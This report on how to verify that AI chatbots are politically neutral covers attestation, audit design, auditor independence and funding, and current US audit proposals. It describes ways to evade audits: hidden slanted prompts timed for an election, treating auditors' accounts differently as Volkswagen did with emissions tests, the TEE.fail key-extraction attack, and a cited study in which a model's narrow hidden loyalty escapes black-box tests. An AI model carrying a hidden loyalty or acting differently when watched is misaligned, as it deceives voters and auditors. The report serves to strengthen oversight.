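The entry on cloud services comes from *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI systems. Google sells protected computing to its cloud customers, but it doesn't offer attestation, or proof of what software a server is running, for answers from Gemini through Vertex AI, its service for businesses. Amazon doesn't offer it for Bedrock either, which sells access to several companies' models. Chan adds that attestation might slow a service down. Apple has shown since 2024 that something similar can work for consumers. Its devices send AI requests to Apple's cloud only if the servers can prove that they run software listed in a public log.

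Attestation could also show that the model people use is the one that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside protected hardware and later giving users proof that their answers come from the tested model. A voter could then know that the Claude or Grok on their phone is the version that scored 95% for even-handedness, although the score would still depend on which questions the auditor chose.

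*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes attestation for a public funder, notes that the proof depends on trust in the chip's manufacturer and on how current the company's published list of approved software is. Physical access to the servers is another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with Intel's protected hardware. This matters when the suspect is the owner, because a company such as SpaceX has physical access to the servers in its own data centres. An agency or newspaper would be safer if an independent company operated the servers.

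Even perfect attestation would not stop a developer from training a political slant into the model and then attesting to a neutral prompt. But retraining would take days or weeks, while editing a prompt takes minutes, and the altered model would have a new hash, which would give testers a reason to repeat their questions. Attestation would also make it much harder to hide a secret instruction used only in the final week of a campaign.

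## Judging an outside audit

Attestation can prove which prompt and model produced an answer, but somebody still has to test that model and report the results. An outside audit makes a developer's claims more credible only if the developer can't steer it. To judge that, readers need to know who chose the questions, who paid, what the auditor could see and whether the auditor tested the same model the public uses. They also need to know whether the developer could have suppressed the results and whether the auditor tests again after changes.

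### How an honest audit can mislead

If an auditor lets the developer define the task, the report can be accurate but assess the wrong thing. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers may mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but Llama 4's test results show that the problem is real. Meta reported excellent refusal rates for the model, yet it came last when Anthropic compared different models' answers to matching requests.

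*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors choose their own measures, and that companies be allowed to correct factual errors but not to influence the conclusions. Choosing good measures is hard even for an independent auditor. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want to know.

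Developers can also withhold unfavorable audit results. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 outside evaluators typically worked under confidential contracts, and developers had substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of their work. Suppose five auditors test a slanted model, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing the slant. The chance that at least one of them gives the model a clean report is 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%, and a developer that controls publication could release that report and withhold the others. Medical researchers address selective publication by registering trials before they start. If auditors announced each test in advance, readers would notice when a report was never published.

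The model an auditor tests may not be the one the public uses. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI developer could similarly treat an auditor's account differently, so the auditor should repeat part of the test from ordinary accounts that the developer can't link to the audit.

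Audits go out of date. Brundage and colleagues describe most current assessments as one-off snapshots and warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

The inequality from the start of this report shows how often an auditor would need to test. Suppose a developer adds a slanted instruction for the last seven days of a campaign. An auditor who tests on one random day per quarter has a 7 in 90 chance, or about 8%, of testing that week. If the developer would lose ten times as much from exposure as it gains from the tilt, it must face a 10% chance of getting caught to be deterred, so even a flawless quarterly test would not be enough.

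An auditor who tested on one random day in every calendar week would do far better. At worst, the seven days of the tilt are split three and four between two calendar weeks, and the chance that both tests fall outside the tilt is 4/7 × 3/7 ≈ 24%. That leaves at least a 75% chance of testing during the tilt. If the test reliably detected it, this would deter even the hypothetical owner whom nobody could dismiss, since deterring that owner required a 50% chance of detection.

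### What each kind of access can support

The table assumes that an auditor with deeper access can also do everything in the rows above.

| Access | A lean | A lean towards the owner's interest | A deliberate lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the consumer app | Yes, in the product that people use | Yes, if the auditor writes down the owner's interest beforehand and tests competitors too | No, though a sudden change is a reason to ask for records |
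| API without the consumer prompt | Yes, in the model with fewer added instructions | Yes, and comparing it with the app can show whether the app adds to the lean | No |
| Internal instructions and change logs | Yes, with dates that can link a change in the answers to an edit | Yes, including instructions for particular users or subjects | Often, for prompts and search settings, if the log names who approved them |
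| Training data and weights | Yes, possibly including leans that the test questions missed | Sometimes, if the data favours the owner's causes | Sometimes, if records show why someone chose the data |

Even complete logs may not show who asked for a change, so an auditor would also need to read messages and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors' access include governance records and staff interviews.

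Most existing tests of political bias belong in the top two rows. Journalists and academics see only the model's answers, often through an API. The New York Times got somewhat further by rerunning Grok's published prompts. Federal agencies could do the same by asking vendors for their prompts, though the public may never see what the agencies receive.

Developers have all four kinds of access when they test their own models, but readers see only what the company publishes. Published scores like Anthropic's and OpenAI's therefore couldn't reveal a deliberate tilt that management wanted to hide.

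Government evaluators have had more access than most outsiders. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that some work with government institutes has included access to models' written reasoning and to internal documents. The developers fixed safety problems that these tests found. But the tests concerned safety and security, as does the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. Newsday (2026) reports that, if the developer agrees, the order lets the government spend up to a month before release examining advanced models for national security risks.

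Secrecy limits how much such a review can help voters. On 9 September, a group of AI policy advocates sent Trump ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), asking him to publish the confidential framework behind these reviews. Officials would also be poor judges of neutrality, since the models answer questions about them. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic, is a vice chair of the White House task force on AI.

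### What a clean result leaves open

If an auditor checks n randomly chosen answers and finds no slant, simple arithmetic limits how common a slant can be. When a share p of all answers is slanted, the chance that every answer in the sample is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p ≈ 3 / n.

If an auditor checks 1,500 political answers and finds none slanted, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of such answers are slanted. This rules out the broad tilt an owner would need to shift opinion across a whole country. But 0.2% of ChatGPT's political answers could still amount to tens of thousands a day. The calculation also relies on the auditor recognising every slanted answer, which is optimistic.

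More importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of questions in the sample. If a bias affected one political question in 10,000, such as those about a single Senate race, a random sample of 1,500 would have only a 14% chance of including one of them. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that a narrow hidden loyalty can escape tests based only on a model's answers, and that checking the training data works better. Passing such tests therefore can't rule out a rare or targeted bias, which could matter in a close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

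Extra questions about the races and laws the owner has spent money on would reduce this gap, but they wouldn't help with an interest that nobody outside the company knew about.

### Who could satisfy both parties

Three outside partners give Anthropic feedback on its election safeguards: the Collective Intelligence Project, the Foundation for American Innovation and the Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Lucas (2026) objected to the sources of their funding in *AI Claims Political Neutrality—but ‘Election Safeguards’ Partners Are Flush With Left-Leaning Cash*, published in the Daily Signal, a conservative news site.

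The Collective Intelligence Project has received money from the Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network, which Lucas links to left-leaning causes. Its advisers include a former director of the left-wing group MoveOn and a deputy finance chair of the Democratic National Committee. The Foundation for American Innovation leans right and has received more than $300,000 a year from each of two conservative foundations, but it has also received $976,000 from Coefficient Giving, a funder backed by the Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz. The Future of Free Speech has received smaller grants from libertarian and free-market groups.

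Anthropic answered that it works with experts and institutions "whose affiliations and funding span the political spectrum", and that its own tests and independent assessments consistently show balanced answers. The first claim is fair for the three partners taken together. "Consistently" is harder to defend, because Claude often gave only left-leaning arguments in the Washington Post's test a month later.

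Two of the partners also replied. The Foundation for American Innovation said that no funder provides more than 10% of its revenue. The Future of Free Speech pointed to its research. In 2024 it found that chatbots were more likely to refuse requests for right-of-centre content than for left-of-centre content, and a year later it found fewer refusals on controversial subjects overall. Such findings are better evidence of how a group treats the right than a list of its donors is. The group obtained them by testing which prompts chatbots would answer, which requires no inside access.

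Lucas's article reports a more direct conflict of interest than the donors' politics. The Ford Foundation bought $5 million of Anthropic shares in 2024, the Omidyar Network bought about 50,000 shares, and Moskovitz was an early investor. Two of the three partners have therefore taken money from funders with a financial interest in Anthropic or ties to someone who has one. Nothing suggests this changed their advice, but a Republican and a Democrat could agree that it is a problem.

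Anthropic also chose the partners itself. Even a balanced panel depends on the developer if the developer can replace any member whose findings it dislikes.

Vote counting is a useful model for an AI audit. Both parties send observers, who can see the same ballots and object in public, so election officials don't have to find counters without political opinions. In an AI audit, each party could name a team of raters, and both teams would score the same answers without knowing which model wrote them. The auditor would publish the two sets of scores separately.

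Separate scores from each party's team would avoid the deadlock that often stops the Federal Election Commission, where at most three of the six members may belong to one party and most decisions need four votes. If both teams found a lean in the same direction, the developer could hardly blame partisanship. If they disagreed, readers could judge the answers themselves. However, both teams might overlook a slant against smaller parties or against a view that both reject.

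### The audits now on offer

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to promote outside audits of the most advanced developers. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports that AVERI wants to help set the standards and leave regular auditing to others. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which appeared alongside the launch, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels":

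- AAL-1 is the best of current practice, with limited access and heavy reliance on what the company tells the auditor.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information and covers the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
- AAL-3 takes less on trust, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out serious deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either, and Kahn describes it as strong enough to support international treaties.

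An auditor checking whether an owner has secretly ordered that a model be politically biased has to rule out deception. An AAL-2 audit might catch a careless order that left traces in the change log, but a determined owner could keep such an order out of the records.

The proposal's list of risks covers misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not political neutrality. An employee's secret edit might count as sabotage, which comes under information security. A political tilt that the owner ordered doesn't fit any of these categories well, because the company intended it.

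Lawmakers have concentrated on similar dangers. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes new laws in Illinois, California and Virginia. Only the Illinois law requires developers to undergo audits. A draft federal bill from June 2026, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has a section on independent verification. The European Union's code of practice comes closer to the question of neutrality, since the risks it requires developers to assess include large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Kahn notes that the code also calls for giving external evaluators free access.

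The largest voluntary commitment is the White House accord of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and a committee of independent directors. Musk and Brockman, both major donors to Trump's side, signed for their companies. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

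| Arrangement | What auditors or evaluators examine | Political neutrality | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVERI's proposal | Safety and security across the whole company | Not among the listed risks | Nobody is bound by it |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers' plans for preventing catastrophes | Outside its focus | Developers of the most advanced models, by law |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nothing yet, since the laws set up standards and a register for auditors | Depends on the standards | Auditors, who must register |
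| White House accord | Controls on capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks | Not mentioned | SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily |

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the six signatories have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They set no date for finishing the audits. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

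By early 2027, SpaceX could truthfully say that an outside auditor was examining Grok, although nobody had asked the auditor to look at politics. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A reader who sees "independently audited" should first check what the audit covered.

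### When the audited company pays

Financial auditing is the obvious model for these proposals, and it has the same main weakness. Companies pay the accountants who check their books, so an accountant who finds fault may lose the client. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron, which had hidden huge debts, collapsed the next year, and Andersen collapsed soon after.

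The Transparency Coalition sees Andersen's collapse as a sign that auditors have strong reasons to be honest, because a single fraud can destroy them. But EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion probably didn't exist, and EY is still one of the world's four largest accounting firms.

After Enron, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring a company's auditor, barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord also uses a committee of directors, but this is a weaker safeguard at SpaceX and Meta, where Musk and Zuckerberg can replace the directors who would receive a report about them.

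Brundage and colleagues want an inspection board for AI auditors, similar to the one for accounting auditors, with standards that the government approves. For political neutrality, this would again have officials judging answers about themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the accounting board, and the commission's leaders forced out the board's chair after a change of president in both 2021 and 2025.

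The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes their experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while independent checks found that 59% did.

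The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much payment alone mattered, but the result suggests that the same combination of changes could work for AI companies.

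Such a fund needn't be expensive. AVERI is trying to raise $13 million to employ 14 people for two years. If six developers shared the cost of a body that size, each would pay about $1.1 million a year.

AVERI's own finances show how hard it is to avoid every tie to the industry. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage lists Coefficient Giving and several current or former employees of AI companies among AVERI's donors, and says that Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab have offered it free use of their models. No donor provides most of its money. AVERI discloses these ties, and they matter less for a think tank than for an auditor, but a body that judged Claude's neutrality would need stricter rules.

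### An audit that would make a promise believable

The developer would first have to promise something measurable, such as the 3-point limit on unequal treatment suggested earlier. The audit could then work as follows:

- **Access:** The auditor tests the consumer app from ordinary accounts, as well as the API. It can read all system prompts, search settings, routing rules, change logs and post-training guidelines, search the training data for slanted material, and interview the staff who approve changes.
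- **Timing:** The auditor tests before each major release and on one random day every week, then daily for the six weeks before a national election. A change to the political instructions triggers a new test.
- **Sample:** Each full round has at least 750 matching pairs, enough to detect a 3-point gap fairly reliably. The auditor writes the questions and asks them as a liberal, as a conservative and as someone who reveals no politics. A separate set covers candidates and laws on which the owner or executives have spent money.
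- **Publication:** The auditor announces every round in advance and publishes the questions, answers and both parties' ratings afterwards, within two days during a campaign. The developer can correct factual errors and protect security secrets, but it can't delay or veto the report.
- **Funding:** Developers pay into a common fund under a fixed formula, and the fund assigns auditors by lot for fixed terms. Auditors disclose their donors, own no shares in AI developers and accept no other work from them. A developer can't dismiss an auditor or withhold its fee because of a finding.
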